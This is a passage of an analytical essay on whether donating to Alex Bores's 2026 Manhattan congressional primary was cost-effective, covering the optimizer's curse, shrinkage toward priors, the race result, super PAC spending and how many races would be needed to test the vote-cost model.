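| no minimum | 50 | 4.3 times |
| $10 | 31 | 2.7 times |
| $36 | 18 | 1.5 times |
| $50 | 15 | 1.3 times |
| $100 | 10 | 0.8 times |

The evidence for a factor of ten covers the middle half of the range. The very low costs per vote come from the shape of the curve, which analysts usually choose for convenience. If a vote costs at least $50, averaging properly gains only about 30%, much less than the uncertainty in the $300 figure itself.

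### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

Donors do not choose campaigns at random. According to *Coming around to political donations*, Neyman was putting together a group in autumn 2025 to "identify and rank" political donation opportunities. Neyman ranked Bores first.

When people choose the option with the highest estimate, they tend to overestimate its value, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed on average.

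In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average is 1.54, according to results reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The bias is smaller if one option is clearly better than the others, but it shrinks slowly as the gap grows. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper mistakenly gave this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) attributes to an error in their simulation.

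Errors in the vote-margin model multiply the estimate, so the calculation has to use logarithms. Suppose ten campaigns are equally good and each estimate has a 50% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value. The campaign with the highest estimate will then typically look about five times as good as it is. This is close to a worst case, because real campaigns differ in quality and their estimates share some errors.

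Smith and Winkler point out that shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse. If Neyman applied his rule of thumb of $100 per vote to every primary and the true figure was $200, he would overestimate the cost-effectiveness of donating to each by a factor of two, but their ranking would not change. The error would still matter when he compared a primary with a charity, since the charity's estimate doesn't depend on the cost of a vote.

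Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the usual mistake is expecting too much from that choice. But if some estimates are much less reliable than others, the ranking itself can mislead. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated estimates for 30 imaginary charities, with errors four times as large for half of them. The two groups of charities were equally good on average. The highest estimate belonged to a charity in the less reliable group 93% of the time, and picking that charity was usually the wrong choice. Always picking the charity with the highest estimate in the more reliable group saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

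This matters most for Neyman's comparison with causes outside AI. GiveWell can draw on randomised trials for its top charities, while the estimate for Bores depends on guesses about Congress and AI. A grant for AI safety research is also speculative, so the gap in uncertainty between it and a donation to Bores is smaller.

The person making an estimate may also favour the candidate. Neyman was asking readers to donate, had met Bores and liked him, and could name only minor reservations. He said he aimed for an unbiased assessment, but worried that people would be more reluctant to share arguments against donating than arguments for it. Several of his choices were cautious, including his multiplier for early money. Even a donor who trusts him completely faces a selection problem, because few people publish long analyses of candidates who look mediocre.

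### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would have expected before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior:

revised value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

In titotal's simulation, the prior was zero and the true values had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The more reliable estimates had errors of 50 lives, so w was 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives fell to 200. The less reliable estimates had errors of 200 lives, so w was 0.2 and an estimate of 250 lives fell to 50.

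The donor can apply the same formula to the logarithm of the cost per percentage point. As an invented example, suppose that before reading any estimate for Bores, a donor expected a point in a competitive primary to cost about $400,000, with a middle-50% range of $200,000 to $800,000. The table combines these figures with Neyman's estimate of $105,000, first using the width of Neyman's own range and then the width of Dickens's.

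| Reliability of the $105,000 | Weight on the estimate | Revised median cost | Cost implied by the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman's range (factor of 4.3) | 0.48 | $210,000 | $160,000 |
| Dickens's range (factor of 10.6) | 0.26 | $285,000 | $190,000 |

The last column averages the effect per dollar over the uncertainty that remains after shrinking. Without a prior, averaging over Dickens's range would cut the cost from $105,000 to about $23,000, mostly because the range has a tail of implausibly cheap votes. The prior removes most of that tail, so the donor should shrink first and then average. With both steps, the gift is a little over half as effective as it would be under Neyman's single figure.

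Choosing the prior is the hard part. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and titotal accepts that a badly chosen correction could make an estimate worse. Nobody has a record of what a percentage point cost in past primaries, so the $400,000 figure is no better founded than Neyman's $300 per vote. A donor also has to avoid correcting twice. GiveWell, for example, already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because it depends heavily on one experiment, and titotal thinks a second discount for the same reason would be a mistake.

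### The larger uncertainty about a win

All of this concerns the chance of winning. Neyman's estimate that a win would reduce existential risk by 1 in 5,000 is much less certain. The next table shows an illustrative range for each of the four guesses behind that estimate. Half a percentage point would suit someone who puts the total risk from AI at about 1%, and 0.2% is roughly one member's share of Congress if all members count equally.

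| Guess | Neyman's figure | Illustrative middle-50% range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in risk between wise and unwise US decisions | 5 points | 0.5 to 10 points | 20 |
| Congress's share of the government's influence | 10% | 5% to 20% | 4 |
| Improvement in Congress from having Bores there | 2% | 0.2% to 4% | 20 |
| Multiplier for work outside Congress | 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Reduction in existential risk from a win | 2 basis points | 0.03 to 2.7 basis points | about 90 |

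Neyman's two basis points are near the top of the combined range because two of the four ranges extend much further below his figure than above it, and a third doesn't extend above it. The ranges also leave out the possibility that a win would do harm.

Combining this with Dickens's range gives a cost of about $3 million to $530 million per basis point, a factor of about 160. Learning the exact cost of a percentage point would reduce that factor only to 90, while learning the exact value of a win would reduce it to 11. Five to ten more hours of research on the cost of a percentage point would therefore do little to settle whether the gift meets the $100 million benchmark.

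More research on existential risk may not narrow the range much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that every such estimate is partly invented, and that even detailed data, such as death tolls from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, can leave the risk of an extreme event very unclear. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on these forecasts. A donor can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a number, because choosing between Bores and another cause implies a view about how much a win would matter.

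Averaging is even more likely to mislead here than it was for votes. If the reduction in risk is lognormal with the range in the table, its average is about 270 times its median. Half of that average comes from cases in which a single win reduces existential risk by more than 200 percentage points, which is impossible.

Shrinking the estimate toward a prior gives a more sensible answer. In December 2025, Neyman thought that a gift to Bores did 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity. Suppose a donor's prior is centered on the two being equally good, with a middle-50% range spanning a factor of ten. If the only uncertainty were Dickens's, the donor would shrink the 25 to about 5. Adding the uncertainty about the value of a win lowers it to about 2. That calculation leaves out the first guess in the table, on the assumption that the charity's value depends on that guess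 as much as the value of the gift to Bores does.

A donor with a wider prior, spanning a factor of 100, would end up at about 6. The difference between 2 and 6 comes entirely from the prior, and further study of the 12th district would not show which prior is right.

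## What have actual races shown?

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district on 23 June 2026 by 4,303 votes, or 4.0 percentage points. In the certified count, Micah Lasher received 41,940 of the 107,890 votes and Bores received 37,637. Jack Schlossberg came third with 11,719.

### The forecasts and the count

In October, Neyman gave Bores, the candidate he supported, a 20% chance of winning, and in April he raised that to 30%. His October guess at the vote shares was 35% for Lasher and 25% for Bores. Lasher won with 38.9% to Bores's 34.9%, so Neyman's guess was about 4 points too low for Lasher and 10 points too low for Bores.

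Turnout was 20% higher than the 90,000 Neyman had assumed. With the correct turnout and nothing else changed, his October estimate of the cost per percentage point from advertising alone would have been about $228,000 instead of $190,000.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Lower is better. The table also shows how the forecasts did on the vote margin, using the bell curves that match each forecaster's chance of winning and decisive-vote probability.

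| Forecast | Chance of winning | Brier score | Expected margin | Chance of a margin within 500 votes of the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, October 2025 | 20% | 0.04 | −14,600 | 1.9% |
| Neyman, April 2026 | 30% | 0.09 | −7,700 | 2.7% |
| Smith and markets, June 2026 | 38% | 0.14 | −2,900 | 4.2% |

Brier score and margin error rank the forecasts in opposite orders. The October forecast has the best Brier score because it gave Bores the lowest chance of winning, and he lost. But the June forecast was much closer to the actual margin, which is what the vote-margin model depends on. The actual margin was within 0.6 standard deviations of each forecast's predicted margin, so it is not strong evidence against any of them.

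Bores needed 4,304 more net votes to win. The next table prices them at the three published costs per net vote.

| Cost per net vote | Cost of closing the gap | Donations of $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 (Neyman, October) | $1.3 million | 369 |
| $700 (Neyman, April) | $3.0 million | 861 |
| $875 (Smith, June) | $3.8 million | 1,076 |

This is a lot of donors for a House primary. Smith reports that the median open-seat candidate who raises substantial money has only 28 donors who give the full $7,000. Closing the gap with volunteers would have taken about 12,900 hours of skilled canvassing, or nearly 130 people over two weeks at Smith's rate for full-time volunteers.

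Nobody knew the size of the gap beforehand, so we can't judge from these prices whether donating was a good decision. But they show that closing the gap would have taken no more money than was already in the race.

### What did the outside money buy?

Outside groups spent more than $39 million on the primary, according to Federal Election Commission records cited in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). The table combines several sources to show where that money came from and how much the two leading campaigns raised themselves.

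| Source of money | Helped | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs that favour AI safety rules | Bores | $19 million |
| Nuestro PAC, spending against Lasher | Bores and other rivals | $2 million |
| Bores's campaign, raised by 3 June | Bores | $3.7 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, through Stand for New York PAC | Lasher | $10 million |
| Leading the Future, spending against Bores | Lasher and other rivals | $8 million |
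| Lasher's campaign, raised by 3 June | Lasher | $2.6 million |

Rogelberg gives the figures for the two AI factions. The Nuestro PAC figure comes from *Micah Charles Lasher*, a page on a campaign finance dashboard. Stand for New York's filing with the FEC (2026) shows it had received the whole $10 million by 3 June and spent $8.7 million of it. The four outside amounts add up to $39 million, which matches the total from FEC records.

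Other tallies are lower. WYSU (2026) reported that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $15 million on messages for and against Bores. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had counted $9.7 million by 4 June, of which $5.5 million supported Bores. If the tracker covered the same groups as Rogelberg, those groups spent more than two thirds of the $19 million in the last three weeks.

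At Neyman's April price of $700 per net vote, $19 million would have bought about 27,100 net votes, equal to 72% of all the votes Bores received. By the same estimate, he would have lost by about 31,000 votes, or 29 points, without the money. That is hard to believe, because polls in mid-May showed him level with Lasher when these groups had spent at most $5.5 million.

The $700 was the price of the campaign's next vote, so it should not apply to a sum five times what the campaign had raised. The table shows how much the answer changes if the price per vote starts at $700, at the $3.65 million Bores had raised, and rises with the square root of spending, as in Cox's model.

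| Assumption | Net votes from $19 million | Average cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote costs $700 | 27,100 | $700 |
| Price rises with the square root of spending | 15,600 | $1,200 |
| Same, with a super PAC dollar worth half a campaign dollar | 9,400 | $2,000 |

Even the estimate in the last row may be too optimistic. Four polls taken between 6 and 17 May gave Bores an average lead of 1.5 points, but he lost by 4.0. His position worsened by 5.5 points while friendly super PACs probably spent more than $13 million. The opposing super PACs, Leading the Future and Bloomberg's, spent about $5 million in the last three weeks. If each side's money had bought votes at the same price, Bores should have gained ground.

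The polls can't settle this, because three of the four found 28–32% of voters undecided, each had a margin of error of more than four points, and interested groups paid for some polls of this race. Many of the undecided voters may have been leaning towards Lasher, who had the support of most of the party's leaders. One canvasser wrote afterwards that Bores had been relying on high turnout among young progressives, but that Lasher's supporters turned out in greater numbers. Still, on balance, the result gives a donor reason to doubt that late super PAC spending works.

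George Conway's campaign is another reason not to estimate a candidate's votes from campaign spending. It had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, more than the Bores and Lasher campaigns together, but Conway came fifth with 6,588 votes. That is at least $870 for each vote he received, including those he would have won anyway. Bonica found that the top fundraiser usually wins a contested primary, but Conway, the top fundraiser in this one, finished behind Nina Schwalbe, who had raised less than a tenth as much.

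### Did the attacks hurt Bores?

At $700 per vote, Leading the Future's $8 million would have lost Bores about 11,400 votes, well over twice his losing margin. But this is weak evidence that the attacks caused his defeat, because the same calculation implies that the friendly super PACs won him far more than 11,400 votes, which is implausible for the reasons just given.

Smith met voters who had clearly absorbed the attacks. One woman showed him a full-page newspaper advertisement against Bores and insisted it was an article, even when he pointed to the line naming Leading the Future as the sponsor. This is evidence that the advertisements persuaded some people, but it doesn't show how many.

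Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores on balance. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) says his popularity surged after the super PAC Leading the Future targeted him, and calls the contest a draw. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, whose interest in Bores had turned a little-noticed race into national news.

Bores's rise in the polls is poor evidence of a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks, because Lasher, whom the group had not attacked, rose about as much. Bores went from 9% and then 11% in two February polls by Schoen Cooperman Research to an average of 22% in the four May polls. Lasher went from 8% and 6% in the same February polls to an average of 20% in May. Both men were little known in February compared with Schlossberg, and both gained from advertising and news coverage as the vote approached.

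In October, Neyman expected a hostile super PAC to spend about $2 million if it entered the race, but Leading the Future spent four times that. He also reasoned that money spent against Bores could not be used against other candidates. That turned out to be little consolation, because the super PAC still had $31 million for the midterms after the primary, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

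Neyman's October calculation did not account for friendly super PACs, which became the largest spenders in the race. Axios reports that one of them received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, an affiliated 501(c)(4) group. Direct donations from AI company employees were much smaller. By early June, Transformer had counted $186,000 from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's president was helping to fund the attacks.

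The Bores campaign still had $1.8 million on 3 June, nearly half of what it had raised. Some of this was for the general election, so the campaign could not spend it on the primary. It could spend the rest on advertisements in June, when outside groups were also advertising heavily to the same voters by mail and on screens.

### Carrick Flynn and money without a base

Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign in Oregon's 6th district had already shown that a large amount of outside money can have little effect. Outside groups spent $12.3 million to help Flynn and $1.7 million to help his main opponent, Andrea Salinas. Most of the money for Flynn came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded to promote pandemic prevention. One supporter estimated that individual effective altruists gave the campaign roughly another $900,000.

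Salinas won the primary with about 38% of the vote to Flynn's 19%. Neyman's rule of thumb for an ordinary primary is $100 per net vote. At that rate, $12.3 million would have added 123,000 net votes, which is more than the total cast in New York's 12th district in 2026, so the rule fails for sums this large.

Flynn's case avoids much of the usual bias from donors' preference for likely winners, because Bankman-Fried chose Flynn for his priorities. One donor applied Bonica's curve to the race and found that a candidate with Flynn's share of the money, about 90%, should have had roughly an 85% chance of winning. Flynn lost, and got about half as many votes as the winner. If much of the curve reflects donors picking strong candidates, we would expect losses like this when a donor picks for another reason.

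Flynn also had little local support. By mid-April 2022, 2.5% of his itemised donations had come from people in Oregon, compared with 80% of Salinas's. Some effective altruists concluded afterwards that early money helps an unknown candidate but heavy late advertising does not. One race is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is consistent with the research on early fundraising.

Unlike Flynn, Bores had already faced voters in state elections. *Coming around to political donations* counts this in his favor, citing a desire not to repeat earlier mistakes. Bores finished 4 points behind the winner, while Flynn had finished 19 behind. Both had more outside money on their side than any rival did, so the difference in their results probably owes more to the candidates than to the spending.

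### Why is the Iowa estimate weak?

The most encouraging example for campaign spending is Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary. By Smith's account, Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points in the polls. A super PAC then spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who moved 20 points ahead and won by about 25. Smith converts this 40-point swing into about 75,000 votes, which implies an electorate of roughly 190,000. Dividing $10 million by 75,000 gives about $130 per net vote.

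That figure is right only if the super PAC's advertising caused the whole swing. Smith thinks other events in the campaign probably had some effect, and his best guess is $200, which assumes the advertising caused two thirds of the swing. If it caused only a quarter, the price would be $530.

We have no good way to choose among these fractions, because nobody observed the same race without the super PAC. Early primary polls mostly measure which names voters recognise, and large leads often disappear once people start paying attention. Turek's own campaign was also spending money, and the super PAC may have chosen him because its research suggested that voters would like him once they heard about him.

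The same before-and-after comparison gives an implausible result in Manhattan. Bores lost 5.5 points, or about 5,900 votes, between the May polls and the count, while friendly super PACs spent more than $13 million. By this method, every $2,300 spent on his behalf lost him a vote. Hardly anyone believes that, so donors should not rely on the method in Iowa either.

A swing of 40 points is still some evidence that the spending had an effect, and $10 million probably did have some effect in a race where voters knew little about either candidate. The case would be much stronger if Turek's support rose first in the parts of Iowa that saw the advertisements first, because other explanations would then be harder to defend.

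### The AI super PACs' record in 2026

By late June, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections, according to Rogelberg. Groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, and groups that favour lighter regulation $22 million. The industry side had raised far more and was holding much of it back. Leading the Future had put $27.4 million into primaries by 26 October, about 30% of it to oppose Bores. The 12th district was an extreme case, since the most the group spent supporting any candidate was $1.4 million.

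Counting each side's wins would be a poor way to judge this spending, because a super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

The closest contest with heavy AI money was the Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th district, which Representative Valerie Foushee won by 1,202 votes. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, supported her. The network had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by 22 June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Published figures for its spending on Foushee range from about $1.6 million to $2.95 million, and one commentator concluded that the money was almost certainly decisive.

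| Spending for Foushee | Money was decisive if a net vote cost less than | Net votes at $700 | Net votes at $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | $1,330 | 2,290 | 1,140 |
| $2.95 million | $2,450 | 4,210 | 2,110 |

The last column assumes that a super PAC dollar gains half as many votes as a campaign dollar. On three of the four estimates, the spending gained more votes than Foushee won by, and on the fourth it fell slightly short. The spending may well have decided the race, though "almost certainly" is too strong. Votes could have cost more than $1,400, and a full account would also have to include other groups' spending on either side.

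We should also expect one such race by chance. Gelman and colleagues' count implies that about 3.4% of House elections from 1900 to 1992 ended within 1,202 votes, which would be an average of 1.2 in every 35 elections. Commentators pick out the close race afterwards, but the super PAC had to choose its races in advance, and most of its money went to races that were not nearly as close. Donors also have to choose in advance, so a fair estimate of what they get for their money has to include the races where it made no difference.

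In April, Neyman recommended giving $7,000 to Scott Wiener, who won California's 11th district in November. The election results don't show whether donations helped Wiener win or whether donating to Bores, who lost, was a mistake.

### How many races would test the model?

Smith made this point before the New York primary. He predicted that if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, many people would feel short-changed and become less willing to listen to him about elections, while a win would make them think he was right. Yet donations are just as "wasted" in a comfortable win as in a heavy loss. He added that campaigners who judge by results are afraid to try new ideas, because a defeat would discredit whatever they tried.

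Smith had his own credibility at stake, but the statistics support his claim. Suppose a donor was unsure whether Bores's chance of winning, as of October, was 20% or 10%. A loss was 80% likely under the first estimate and 90% likely under the second, so the loss should lower the donor's odds on the 20% estimate by only about 11%.

The loss is even less informative about the figure that matters most, Bores's chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. Neyman put that chance at 1.6%, or about one in 62. Anyone who had put it at half or double that would also have expected Bores not to lose so narrowly in June.

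The table gives estimates of how many races it would take to check different parts of the model. All rows except the third are for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real error.

| What the test checks | What it counts | Races needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a forecast 20% chance of winning is really 10% | wins and losses | about 80 |
| Whether a forecast 1.6% chance of a narrow loss is really 0.8% | losses by under 1,000 votes | about 1,100 |
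| How uncertain the margin is, to within about 10% | all the margins | about 50 |
| Whether an extra $1 million gains any votes | margins, with the money assigned at random | about 1,000 |

The third test needs far fewer races than the second because every result counts, even lopsided ones. The forecaster writes down an expected margin and a standard deviation for each race, then checks whether the actual margins are as spread out as the standard deviations imply. If the actual margins are typically twice as far from the expected margin as predicted, the standard deviations were too small, and the decisive-vote probability in a close race was about double what it should have been.

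This shortcut assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve and that races are independent, and neither assumption is quite true. A national mood can push errors in the same direction in many districts, as happened in November 2026, so fifty races from one year provide less evidence than fifty from several. Still, a group of donors who published a margin forecast for every primary they considered would learn something useful within a few election cycles, including from the races of candidates they decided not to support.

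The cost of a vote is much harder to test in this way. At $700 per net vote, $1 million gains about 1,400 votes, or 1.6 points in a primary with 90,000 voters. But the margin can easily differ from a good forecast by 10 points for unrelated reasons. Just to show that the effect is above zero would take about 490 races with the extra money and 490 without, at a cost of $490 million.

An experiment within one race avoids most of this noise, because all the voters see the same candidates and the same news. In Gerber's experiment in a congressional primary, some wards got mail and others didn't. A super PAC with $19 million to spend on Manhattan could have left a random sample of buildings out of its mailings, then checked the precinct results or surveyed the residents.
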